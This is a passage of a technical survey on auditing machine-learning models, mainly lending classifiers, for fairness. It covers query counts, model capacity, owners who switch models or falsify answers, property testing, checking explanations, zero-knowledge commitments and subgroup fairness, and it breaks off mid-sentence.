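If the sample is accurate to within ε for every model in the family, it doesn't matter which model the owner picks, as long as it matches the audit answers. Any such model has the same approval rate in the sample, so its true rate is within ε of the sample rate. The table gives a number of random queries large enough to estimate one approval rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

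| What the estimate covers | Models in the family | Random queries |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model the auditor queried | 1 | 738 |
| Any scorecard with 40 questions, points from −10 to 10 and a whole-number cutoff from −400 to 400 | about 6 × 10⁵⁵ | about 26,400 |
| Any network with 50 million weights of 16 bits each | 2 to the power of 800 million | about 111 billion |

The second and third figures are upper limits, and a cleverer auditor might need far fewer queries. Still, this is a clear case of simplicity making verification easier. Simplicity here means low capacity, which a short description in bits guarantees. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the family's size, so covering the scorecard's enormous family takes only about 36 times as many queries as covering a single model.

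Choosing the best queries is computationally hard. Yan and Zhang proved that no algorithm running in time polynomial in the number of models and inputs can approximate Cost(F) to within a factor of 0.3 ln|F|, unless every problem in the class NP has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial. Their proof connects the auditor's problem to finding the decision tree of least depth, a problem already known to be hard to approximate. Even an algorithm that ran in time polynomial in the number of models would be too slow for a family of 10⁵⁵ models.

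The paper also gives a practical method that never computes the cost. A learning algorithm guesses the owner's model. The auditor then builds a set of queries that would leave a spread of at most 2ε if the guess is right about all of them. To build this set, the auditor repeatedly trains two models that agree with the guess on the queries so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest, and adds queries on which the two differ. The audit ends if the owner's answers match the guess. Otherwise, the learner uses the mismatch to improve its next guess, and a good learner makes at most log₂|F| wrong guesses.

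This convenience comes with a weaker guarantee. In the worst case, the method may need Cost(F) multiplied by three further factors. For the 40-question scorecard, those factors come to roughly 700,000 before any constants. The method also has to train many models from the declared family. Godinot and colleagues note that the only tests so far used linear models on small data sets, and they consider the method too slow for large models.

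### Families that can fit anything

Godinot and colleagues asked whether clever querying is worth this trouble at all. They proved that it is useless when the family can produce every possible labelling of the population. If a and b are the shares of the two groups that the auditor has queried, the spread is

$$2 - (a + b)$$

whichever people the auditor chose and whatever the answers were. After an audit of 10% of each group, the spread is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, or 180 percentage points. If the audited people show no gap, the owner can approve everyone else in one group and refuse everyone else in the other, for a gap of 90 points in either direction. To guarantee an error of at most five points, the auditor has to query 95% of both groups.

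Only the share of each group that the auditor queries matters, so a random sample with the same shares does as well as any adaptive strategy. The auditor can still reduce the spread by choosing how to divide the queries between the groups. With 300 people in one group and 700 in the other, 100 queries leave a spread of 1.80 if the auditor queries 10% of each group, and 1.67 if the auditor queries only the smaller group.

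Few model families can fit everything, so Godinot and colleagues also worked out the spread for a model whose capacity they could adjust. Their "dictionary" is in effect a list of at most m approved people, and it refuses everyone else. Its VC dimension is m. Each approved person the auditor finds uses up one place, and the owner can fill the remaining m′ places freely. The owner gets the widest gap by giving them all to one group. In a population with groups of 300 and 700 people, an audit of 10% of each group that finds nobody on the list leaves the following spreads.

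| Places on the list | Spread after the audit |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.48 |
| 300 | 1.33 |
| 630 or more | 1.80 |

Beyond 630 places, the list is long enough to approve all the unaudited people in either group, and extra capacity makes no difference.

Large trained models can behave much like the longest lists. Many can fit their training data perfectly, even when the labels are random, and still predict well on new cases when the labels are real. Godinot and colleagues extend their result to families with this ability, though the spread shrinks as the models' error on the remaining cases grows. Without lying to the auditor, an owner with such a family can add the audited cases and their answers to its training data and then pursue any aim it likes in all other cases.

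They then tested the link between capacity and spread on four types of model: linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. They tried about 500 combinations of model type and settings, such as the maximum depth of a tree, and treated each combination as its own family. The models predicted whether 395 students would pass an exam, whether 6,172 defendants would reoffend (the COMPAS data) and whether 22,268 adults would earn $50,000 or more. Each audit queried the model about a random 10% of the people in the data set.

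The spread rose with capacity on all three data sets. On the student and income data, where some trees reached the maximum capacity, it came close to its largest possible value. Linear models and perceptrons had a very small spread on the income data and on COMPAS, whatever their settings. They were harder to audit on the student data, because a tenth of the 395 students is only 39 people, too few to constrain a model with a few dozen weights tightly. Whether a model is simple enough to audit therefore depends on how many cases the auditor can query.

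The effect was weaker on COMPAS, where no family had a capacity above about 0.2. This is probably because many defendants have identical entries in the data, and a model can't produce different outputs for identical inputs. If so, coarse inputs can protect an auditor even when the model is complex, much as the ten-question scorecard's 1,024 rows do.

On COMPAS and the income data, the settings that predicted best had fairly low capacity and a spread near zero, so an owner who wants an accurate model would tend to pick one that is easy to audit. But an owner who wanted to frustrate the auditor could choose the settings with the largest spread, which usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The exceptions were trees and linear models on the student data.

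That last comparison is between the most accurate model in the hard-to-audit family and the most accurate model overall, but the model an owner would switch to in order to discriminate could be much less accurate than either.

### Updates that keep the gap the same

Requiring a new model to repeat all the old answers is hard on honest owners, who retrain their models when markets or customers change. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* points out that the audit set in Yan and Zhang's approach can be about as large as the one needed to reconstruct the model. An owner who must preserve that many answers can barely change the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* also objects that keeping the answers can restrict an update far more than keeping the gap would.

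*On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) lets the owner change any of the model's answers as long as the gap stays the same. The auditor receives the current model's decisions on randomly drawn cases. The owner tells the auditor which family the next model will come from, but the auditor doesn't know the current model's family. In the weak version of the task, the auditor estimates the gap and finds one model in the new family that matches it as closely as possible. In the strong version, the auditor finds all the models in that family that match. A lender that wants to replace a linear model with a random forest could use the strong version's result to see which forests it may use.

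The SP dimension (for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity) measures the new family's capacity. It resembles the VC dimension but counts labellings as one when they produce the same gap between the groups' approval rates. Suppose straight lines can label three applicants, two from group A and one from group B, in all eight ways. Approving all three and approving none both give a gap of zero, and if only one applicant from group A gets the loan, the gap is the same whichever one it is. The eight labellings therefore produce only five gaps: −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100 points. The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the largest such count, so these three applicants contribute log₂ 5, or about 2.3, compared with a VC dimension of 3.

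According to Ajarra and Basu, the weak task requires a number of samples at least proportional to the SP dimension divided by ε², and that many is enough, up to logarithmic factors. A family with infinite VC dimension also has infinite SP dimension, so they conclude that no finite sample is enough to audit it in either version of the task.

This lower bound can't apply to measuring the current gap, because random sampling does that equally well for every family. Any extra samples must be needed to produce a matching model. Even for that task, one step of the proof in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* wrongly counts every pair of applicants whom two models compare differently as adding to the difference between the models' gaps. If two applicants are from the same group and each model approves only one of them, but not the same one, the models' decisions differ for both applicants while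 their gaps are the same. The impossibility result is more plausible for the strong task, since listing every matching model requires a sample that is accurate for the whole family at once.

### When the answers are false

In both of these games, the owner answers the audit queries truthfully. Volkswagen's diesel cars, by contrast, had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an owner who cheats a model audit in the same way.

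Declaring a model family doesn't help the auditor, even though it gives some idea of what honest answers look like. If the owner knows which sets of answers the auditor would find plausible, and at least one of them is fair, the owner can submit that set. The proof is a few lines long and applies to both simple and complex families.

A private set of correctly labelled cases works better. The auditor queries the model on these cases and suspects manipulation if too many answers differ from the labels. The owner's safest response is to close the gap between groups by changing as few answers as possible. Suppose the audit covers 500 people from each group, and the model approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Changing 100 refusals to approvals in the second group removes the gap. This changes 10% of all the answers, but if the owner picks borderline applicants, about whom the model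 is right only half the time, the number of mismatches with the labels hardly changes.

When the labels show no gap between the groups, the changes that make the owner's answers look fair also bring them closer to the labels. Under the geometric assumptions of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the chance of detecting the manipulation is then zero.

They tested this defence on census records, predicting who has a job, and on photographs of celebrities, predicting features such as whether the person is smiling. To simulate a dishonest owner, they used four standard algorithms for making models fairer. These hid gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, in most cases nearly all of the original unfairness. They then let the auditor query up to 5,000 labelled cases. The gap that an owner could hide fell towards zero for smiling, but some of it remained hidden for another facial feature and for both employment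 models.

An easy task helped the auditor. Smiles are easy to recognise, so a good model's predictions rarely differ from the labels, and the auditor can set a strict limit on mismatches. Choosing a simpler model did not help, because the owner could still hide part of the gap with logistic regression, a linear model, as well as with gradient-boosted trees.

An auditor can also try to outvote false answers. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* replaces each query with many queries about similar people and takes the most common answer. If the owner falsifies each answer with probability p, and the honest answer for a similar person differs with probability ρ, then a single answer is wrong with probability at most β = p + ρ − pρ. To get N query results right with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to repeat each query

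$$\frac{2}{(1-2\beta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

times. For 1,000 queries, 95% confidence and ρ = 10%, this means 110 repetitions if the owner falsifies 20% of its answers, and 3,312 if it falsifies 40%. The method needs β to stay below one half. An owner who can recognise the auditor has no reason to stop at 40%.

### How freely owners can switch

The case for low capacity is strongest if the owner can move to any model in the version space. Real owners have less freedom. At the extreme ends of the spread, the lender approves nearly everyone in one group and refuses nearly everyone in the other. If 80% of each group would repay and the groups are equally large, only about half of those decisions are right, and the lender would lose a lot of money. Godinot and colleagues still count such models in the spread.

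An owner can still do harm by changing only a few decisions. As with errors in a copied model, the effect on the gap can be largest when one group is small. Changing 5% of decisions can move the gap by 10 points if the groups are equally large, and by 50 points if the smaller group makes up 10% of the population. These shifts are far smaller than 180 points, but they are enough to turn a lawful model into an unlawful one, and they take much less capacity than fitting every labelling would. The lender may also lose little money if most of the changes affect borderline applicants.

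There is little direct evidence that owners switch models after audits. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite two cases involving Meta. In one, researchers found inconsistencies in data the company had given them. In the other, critics pointed to differences in how Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved before and during a study of polarisation. These cases show that an outside study can describe something other than the normal service, but not that an owner passed an audit and then switched to a worse model that repeats the audited answers.

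Regulators also don't have to let owners switch models after an audit. They could require owners to report every change, or to commit cryptographically to one model. Godinot has studied fingerprinting, which uses a small set of queries to detect whether a model has changed, and found that most published methods do no better than a simple baseline. Fingerprinting doesn't show whether a change was harmful, so an auditor who detects one would then have to measure the new model.

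Repeating the audit often takes the fewest queries. A fresh random sample of 1,476 people per group estimates the new model's gap to within five points with 95% confidence, whatever family the model comes from. For ten such audits to all be accurate with that confidence, each needs 2,397 people per group, or 47,940 queries in total. A single audit that covers every possible switch in a family with unlimited capacity would take 950,000 queries in a population of a million. Repeated audits can still miss a model used between them. If the owner uses a discriminatory model a quarter of the time, ten audits at random moments all miss it with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

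Low model capacity is therefore most valuable to an auditor who gets only one chance to query the model. An auditor who can return without warning needs it much less. But Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report that current regulatory practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance, which gives an owner time to put the compliant model back.

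## Checking what the owner says about the model

An owner's promise about the model can save the auditor a great deal of work. For example, Yan and Zhang's binary search can replace a much larger random sample if the model is linear. But the auditor has to check any promise they rely on, and that also takes work. An owner might promise that the model belongs to a simple family, that the explanations it gives for its decisions are true, or that the model in use is the one the auditor examined.

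### "The model is linear"

Computer scientists study this kind of claim in a field called property testing. A tester for a family must accept every model in the family and reject every model that is ε-far from it, meaning the model disagrees with each member of the family on more than a share ε of the population. The tester must be right with some fixed probability, such as two-thirds, which repeating the test can raise. It may accept or reject a model that is outside the family but not ε-far from it.

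Theorists call a linear classifier a half-space because its boundary cuts the space of possible applicants in two. *Testing Halfspaces over Rotation-Invariant Distributions* (2018) describes a tester for half-spaces, found by Matulef and co-authors, that needs a number of queries polynomial in 1/ε, regardless of the number of features. To use it, the auditor must be able to choose the queries and know that the features either follow a bell curve or are yes-or-no answers with all combinations equally common.

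A simplified version shows why the number of queries needed can be independent of the number of features. Suppose a model approves half of a population whose features are normally distributed. The auditor generates pairs of similar applicants, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two on each standardised feature, and queries the model on both. A linear model gives both members of a pair the same decision two-thirds of the time, whatever its weights, and no other model that approves half the population reaches that rate. For example, a model that approves people who are above average on both of two features, or below average on both, gives the same decision in only five-ninths of pairs. About 600 pairs are enough to tell these two rates apart with 95% confidence, whether each applicant has 20 or 20,000 features.

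An auditor who sees only decisions on random applicants, drawn from an unknown distribution, has a much harder task. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2020) proved that testing whether a model with d features is linear then takes at least on the order of d/log d samples, and testing whether a model is a decision tree of size k takes at least on the order of k/log k.

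The argument connects the number of samples needed to the capacity of linear models. Suppose the population consists of a limited number of applicant types, unknown to the auditor, and a coin toss fixed the decision for each type. If there are no more than about d types, some linear model fits any set of tosses, so the auditor has to accept. If there are many times more types than that, no linear model comes close, and the auditor has to reject. The decisions look equally random in both cases, so the auditor can only estimate the number of types from how often the same one recurs, which takes about d/log d samples.

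*Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) raised the lower bound to d/ε samples, up to a constant factor, which is also the number needed to reconstruct the model to within ε. The most obvious tester, which accepts if some linear model fits every sample, is as good as any, up to that factor. With 200 features, some linear model fits almost any 201 cases, so an auditor usually learns nothing from the first 201 samples about whether the model is linear. For ε = 1%, the total is on the order of 20,000 samples. An auditor with that many could measure the approval rate directly to within a percentage point, without any promise from the owner.

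However, testing membership in a high-capacity family doesn't always take many samples. Blais and colleagues recall an example that can be adapted to lending. The family contains every model that approves all homeowners, regardless of how it treats everyone else. With 30 yes-or-no questions, its VC dimension is 2²⁹, or more than 500 million. Yet 299 random applicants are enough to test membership at ε = 1% with 95% confidence, because the auditor only has to look for a homeowner whom the model refused.

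Choosing the queries doesn't help much with linear models if the population is unknown, because the number needed is still roughly proportional to d (*Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces*, 2026). A newer kind of tester assumes a particular population but may abstain if the real one looks different. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a tester can use about 1/ε queries to check whether a model is a simple rule list, however many questions the form has. A tester that makes no assumption needs at least about √d. The saving is smaller for linear models, where the tester in *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) needs about $d^{2/3}$ queries. If the applicants don't match the assumption, an auditor may make all these queries and get no verdict.

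None of these tests rules out rare exceptions. At ε = 1%, a model may pass if it follows a scorecard for 99.5% of applicants and some arbitrary rule for the rest. Among a million applicants, the arbitrary rule would apply to 5,000 people, enough to shift the demographic parity gap noticeably if they all belong to one small group. An owner who plants an exception for one input in a billion will pass almost any test of this kind.

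Closeness to a linear model means even less when approvals are rare. A model that approves one applicant in 1,000 differs in only 0.1% of cases from a linear model that refuses everybody, so it may pass a test for linearity however oddly it picks the people it approves. The auditor could measure disagreement as a share of the approvals instead of the whole population, but *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error* (2025) proves that testing for linearity then takes more work as the number of features grows, even if the auditor can draw random approved cases.

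With white-box access, the auditor can read the code and check whether it computes a weighted sum. If it does, that rules out exceptions, provided that the owner actually runs that code.

### "This explanation is true"

Some owners explain each decision. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how many queries these explanations save an auditor checking whether a model ever uses a particular feature, such as sex. Without explanations, the auditor can query pairs of applicants who differ only in sex. If the two applicants get different decisions in 1% of such pairs, an auditor who tests 299 random pairs has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

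Counterfactual explanations reduce the number of queries the most. A counterfactual is the nearest input that would have received the opposite decision. Suppose a lender measures income and debt in standard deviations from the average, and approves applicants for whom 2 × income − debt is above zero. Someone with an income of −1 and a debt of 1 scores −3 and is rejected. The nearest point on the boundary has an income of 0.2 and a debt of 0.4, so the explanation is "1.2 more income, 0.6 less debt, no change in sex". These changes are proportional to the model's weights (2, −1 and 0), so the lack of change in sex means that the model ignores it. For any linear model, one query with a truthful counterfactual is enough to show whether the model uses sex.

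Other explanations, such as anchors, help less reliably. An anchor is a region around the applicant in which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, the owner's anchors are true but uninformative, and the auditor needs about as many queries as it takes to learn a linear model without explanations. With typical anchors, Yadav and colleagues needed less than half as many queries on a data set about adults' incomes.

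For decision trees, they used the path of tests that led to each decision. The auditor looks for the feature in the path and, if it isn't there, changes one of the applicant's other answers to explore a different branch. This can take as many queries as the tree has nodes, but the averages over 1,000 runs were far lower.

| Data set and tree depth | Nodes in the tree | Nodes that test the feature | Queries with paths | Random queries |
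|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 9 | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Income, 15 | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default, 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, 15 | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |

The number of nodes is a poor guide to these query counts. On the income data, a tree six times larger took no more queries. But every tree in the experiment tested the feature somewhere, so the averages measure how quickly an auditor finds a use of it. To show that a tree never uses the feature, the auditor has to explore all the branches, which takes far fewer queries for a small tree. The method can also raise false alarms, because a tree may test a feature and then make the same decision on both branches.

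All of this assumes an honest owner. If the lender answers every query from a different model, Yadav and colleagues see no way to detect it from the answers, and suggest that a trusted third party hold the real model. If the decisions are real and only the explanations are false, the auditor can check the explanations, but the checks may take as many queries as the explanations saved. Finding a feature that matters in 1% of cases takes 299 random pairs, but estimating how often an anchor is right to within one percentage point takes 18,445 queries, as it would for any other rate. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who suspects lying to ignore anchors.

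False counterfactuals can be just as hard to catch. Suppose the lender's formula secretly adds half a point for one sex, and the owner gives a rejected applicant of the other sex the same explanation as before. The claimed counterfactual is 1.34 units away, and the true one is 1.31 units away. Yadav and colleagues propose sampling points closer to the applicant than the claimed counterfactual until one gets the opposite decision. Here only about one such point in 2,300 gets it, so the auditor would need about 7,000 queries to find one with 95% probability. If the model is known to be linear, the auditor can check more quickly by querying an applicant just short of the claimed boundary, once as each sex, and seeing whether the lender approves only one of them. This doesn't work for all non-linear models, because one might ignore sex at that point and use it elsewhere.

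Customers and campaigners usually can't choose inputs. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied what these groups can achieve by pooling the decisions and explanations that a random set of people received. Each explanation consists of a simple rule and a region around the person in which the rule should match the model. To check it, an auditor needs other people from the same region. If the region holds a share λ of the population, it takes about 1/λ random draws to find one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, and that a number of this order is enough.

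These regions can be extremely small even when the model has a short description. In one of their examples, the population lies on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives one answer on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite answer on the middle one. Any linear explanation of a decision on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, which is less than one person in a billion with 20 features. But if the model is linear everywhere, a single explanation can cover the whole population, and a modest sample is enough to check it.

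Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors of complex, high-dimensional models need access to more than decisions and explanations. For instance, an auditor who can generate realistic applicants inside a region and query the model on them doesn't have to wait for real ones to appear there.

### "This is the model you audited"

Cryptography offers a way to check this claim while the weights stay secret. The owner first computes a commitment, a short string derived from the weights and a random number, and publishes it. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the owner can't later find different weights that match it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe an audit of a language model that proceeds as follows:

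1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which results would pass. Both sides know the model's architecture, but only the owner knows its weights.
2. The owner commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test cases and sends them to the owner.
4. The owner runs the model and returns the result with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts or rejects the result.

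The owner should commit to the model before learning the audit data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that otherwise a certificate may not carry over to new cases. The paper also describes how, after a successful audit, the owner attaches a proof to each decision and the customer checks it against the same commitment.

The proofs are zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Many use the sumcheck protocol, which lets the auditor check a sum of very many terms by looking at only a few numbers. This is useful because most of a neural network's computation is adding up products.

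Suppose the owner claims that the values of f(a, b) = a + 3b + 2ab add up to 10 over the four combinations of a and b being 0 or 1. The owner adds f(a, 0) and f(a, 1) and sends the result, 4a + 3. The auditor checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, 3 and 7, add up to 10. The auditor then picks a random value for a, say 5, at which the formula gives 23. The owner sends f(5, b) = 13b + 5, whose values at b = 0 and b = 1 add up to 23. Finally, the auditor picks a random b, say 2, and checks that 13 × 2 + 5 = 31 matches f(5, 2).

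An owner who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false formula first. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random value from a very large range almost certainly gives different results for the true and false formulas. The owner must then lie again in the next round, and the final check exposes the lie. A sum over 20 such variables has more than a million terms, but checking it takes only 20 rounds. In a real audit, the owner also disguises the messages, and the last check uses the commitment because the auditor can't see the weights.

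Commitment removes the main advantage of low capacity. An owner who must prove that each answer came from the committed model can't switch to another model in the family, so the auditor only has to measure one fixed model. The usual 738 random cases, drawn after the commitment, are then enough to estimate that model's approval rate to within five percentage points, whether the model is a scorecard or a network with 50 million weights.

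Model size matters again when the owner computes the proofs. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving a model's score on one text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. At those rates, proving the scores on 738 texts would take one graphics processor about 3 hours for the smaller model and 27 hours for the larger. Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, but only has to be done once. Liang and colleagues got these figures by adding up separately measured operations, so a complete proof may take longer.

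The type of computation also affects the time. In the same tests, a model with 1.5 billion weights took 42 seconds, while one with 1.1 billion took 53. More than half the time was spent on the softmax function, which these models use to calculate how strongly each token is influenced by the others.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation needed by having the owner prove an upper limit on the parity gap instead of proving many individual decisions. The limit depends on the model's weights and on public statistics about how the two groups' features differ, and the calculation tracks how much each layer could enlarge those differences. The actual gap may be smaller than the limit, so a fair model can still get a poor score.

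Proofs of single answers from large language models remain slow. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 with 8 billion weights.

| What the owner proves | Weights | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of a small image classifier, from individual decisions | 62,000 | 343,000 seconds (estimate) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Upper limit on unfairness, from the weights | 47 million | 343 seconds | Zhang and colleagues |
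| Score on a text of 512 tokens | 125 million | 15.7 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
| Score on a text of 512 tokens | 13 billion | 130.6 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
| One token of output | 8 billion | 150 seconds | *Toward Web 4.0* |

A lender could prove every decision more easily than a chatbot company could. *Toward Web 4.0* reports 2.2 seconds per image for VGG-16, an image classifier with millions of weights. At that speed, a lender that makes 1,000 decisions a day would spend about 37 minutes a day on proofs. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that an earlier system would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token chatbot reply from a model with 13 billion weights. An owner can also reduce the work by proving only a sample of decisions. Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Franzese and co-authors that needs 7,600 proofs instead of a million.

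Much of this computation is needed to keep the weights secret. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), producing a proof for one block of a language model took 41 seconds, checking the proof took 0.18 seconds, and running the block again with the weights in memory took 0.09 seconds. An auditor who has the weights can repeat the calculation in half the time it takes to check the proof, and can use the commitment to confirm that the weights are the right ones.

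Proofs of this kind can also settle the other two claims. If the declared architecture is a weighted sum, a proof that an answer came from the committed weights also shows that a weighted sum produced it, which rules out the exceptions that property testing allows. For explanations, *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) built proofs for LIME, a method that fits a linear model to the decisions on random points near the applicant. On small neural networks, each proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. A proof guarantees that the owner ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but the linear approximation may still be poor.

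When proofs are impractical, an auditor can make lying harder by hiding which answers it checks. In an audit of 400 people, half from each group, an owner whose parity gap is one percentage point over the limit can pass by changing two answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the owner first answers a much larger set of questions. The auditor then retrieves some of the answers using cryptography that hides its selection from the owner. To pass, the owner has to falsify enough answers to make almost any selection look fair, which makes it more likely that the auditor will retrieve a false answer to a question whose true answer it already knows. The protocol works with any model and adds little computation, but it doesn't stop the owner from installing a different model after the audit.

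## Claims about every subgroup or every rival model

Even when the model is fixed and its owner answers honestly, some properties take a lot of work to check because each covers many groups or models at once. For example, "the lender treats no group of applicants much worse than the rest" covers every group, and "no other model would do much better" covers every rival. The work needed to check such claims depends mainly on how rich the collection of groups or rivals is, and usually much less on the audited model.

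### Fair on each attribute, unfair on the combination

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a model that looks fair by race and fair by sex but is as unfair as possible to combinations of the two. Here it is with 400 applicants:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 approved | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
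| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

A lender can refuse every Black woman and every white man and still show a demographic parity gap of zero when an auditor compares men with women, or Black with white applicants. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, recall a court case that raised this problem, in which five Black women sued General Motors over its seniority system. The court did not let them sue on behalf of Black women specifically, partly because the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate.

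A scorecard that gives points only for race and sex cannot produce this table. The points for "Black" and "man" would have to reach the cutoff together, as would those for "white" and "woman", while the other two pairings fell short. This is impossible because both sets of pairings add up to the same total. A scorecard with a single question can produce the table if the answer tracks the combination of race and sex, for instance if the question is whether someone belongs to a club that only Black men and white women have joined. The auditor may not know that the question exists, so Kearns and colleagues assume that the auditor sees only the protected attributes and the decisions.

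They measure the unfairness to a group g by weighting the difference in approval rates by the group's size:

$$\gamma(g) = P(g)\,\left|P(\text{approved}) - P(\text{approved} \mid g)\right|$$

Black women make up a quarter of the applicants, and their approval rate is 50 points below the average, so their weighted score is 12.5 points. Without the weighting, the auditor would need huge samples to measure tiny groups. But the weighting also allows a lender to treat small groups harshly and stay within the auditor's limit. If the lender approves half of all applicants and the limit is one point, it can refuse everyone in any group that makes up less than 2% of applicants.

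As with families of models, the required sample grows slowly with the number of groups. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 subgroups. A random sample of 2,936 applicants is enough to estimate the share of the population that belongs to each subgroup and gets a loan, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within five points of the true share. This is about four times the 738 applicants needed to estimate a single rate. A hundred attributes define about 5 × 10⁴⁷ subgroups and require 22,711 applicants, but a computer that checked a billion subgroups a second would need more than 10³¹ years to go through them.

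Checking every subgroup is practical for short lists of attributes. Eight protected attributes with five values each give 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, subgroups if each attribute can also be left unspecified. Checking can become impractical with longer lists or with richer kinds of group, such as half-spaces, which include everyone whose weighted sum of attributes passes a cutoff. If 18 numbers describe each of 1,000 people, half-spaces can pick out up to about 3 × 10³⁸ different groups.

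### Why the search is hard

A cleverer search might avoid checking every group, but Kearns and colleagues proved that the search problem is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. An agnostic learner looks for the rule in a family that best predicts some labels, without assuming that any rule predicts them perfectly. A weak learner only has to do noticeably better than coin tossing whenever some rule in the family can.

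In an audit, the rules are the groups and the labels are the lender's decisions. Suppose the lender approves half of all applicants. Someone who predicts each decision from membership of a group with unfairness γ is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\gamma$$

In the table above, predicting "refused" for Black women and "approved" for everyone else is right for 300 of the 400 applicants. That is 75%, or 50% plus twice 12.5 points. The group with the greatest unfairness is therefore the one that best predicts the decisions.

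Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve agnostic learning for every population, even when the groups are as simple as half-spaces or conjunctions (combinations such as "Black, female and over 50"). Auditing is equally hard. The number of samples needed is modest because it depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, but the computation can still be infeasible.

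The equivalence also lets auditors search for unfair groups with any learning algorithm that works well on real data. Kearns and colleagues did this with linear regression on a data set about crime in American communities, using groups defined by half-spaces over 18 protected attributes. Such a search can prove a model unfair, because the auditor can measure any suspicious group on a fresh sample, but it can't prove a model fair. Hsu and colleagues point out that regression isn't guaranteed to find the worst group, and that commercial optimisation software can miss it through rounding errors and shortcuts.

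### Groups cut from a bell curve

Worst-case results leave open whether the search is easier on well-behaved populations. Hsu and colleagues studied half-space groups when the features follow a standard Gaussian distribution. When every group's boundary passes through the average applicant, so that each group is exactly half the population, their algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a group within any fixed margin of the most unfair one. The running time can grow steeply as the margin shrinks. The auditor can also test whether the data have the properties the algorithm relies on. If they do and the search finds nothing, the auditor can certify the model as fair to all these groups.

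The guarantee disappears if the boundary can lie anywhere. The proof relies on learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Suppose a lender computes a secret weighted sum of an applicant's features, adds a little random noise, divides by some number T and approves the applicant if the remainder is in the lower half of its range. This rule divides the population into thin parallel stripes that are alternately approved and refused. If each stripe is a fifth of a standard deviation wide and the noise is negligible, one half of the population has an approval rate of about 54% and the other half 46%. If learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm that sees only applicants and decisions can reliably distinguish such a lender, with many features and suitably narrow stripes, from one that tosses a coin for each applicant. Such an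 algorithm therefore can't reliably tell whether an unfair group exists, let alone find one.

*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends this to groups whose boundary passes through the average applicant. The new result concerns margins that shrink slightly faster than 1/√(log d) as the number of features d grows, so it is consistent with the earlier algorithm, which works for a fixed margin. This shrinkage is very slow, since √(ln d) only rises from 2.6 to 3.7 between a thousand features and a million, so there is little room to improve the algorithm.

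### When the model's structure gives the group away

The striped model has a short description, consisting of one weight per feature, the stripe width and the amount of noise. The short description doesn't help a black-box auditor, but an auditor who can read the weights knows which way the stripes run and can measure groups cut along that direction.

For a linear model on Gaussian features, white-box access makes it possible to calculate the worst half-space group exactly. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose score is above average, and the score is a weighted sum of protected and other features. Hsu and colleagues proved that, among groups of the same size, the most unfair is the one that agrees with the decisions most often or least often. Here this means that the auditor should predict the score from the protected features by ordinary linear regression and take the half of the population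 with the higher predictions. The regression coefficients follow from the model's weights and the correlations between features, so the auditor only has to solve a system of linear equations. If ρ is the correlation between the predicted and actual scores, the unfairness is

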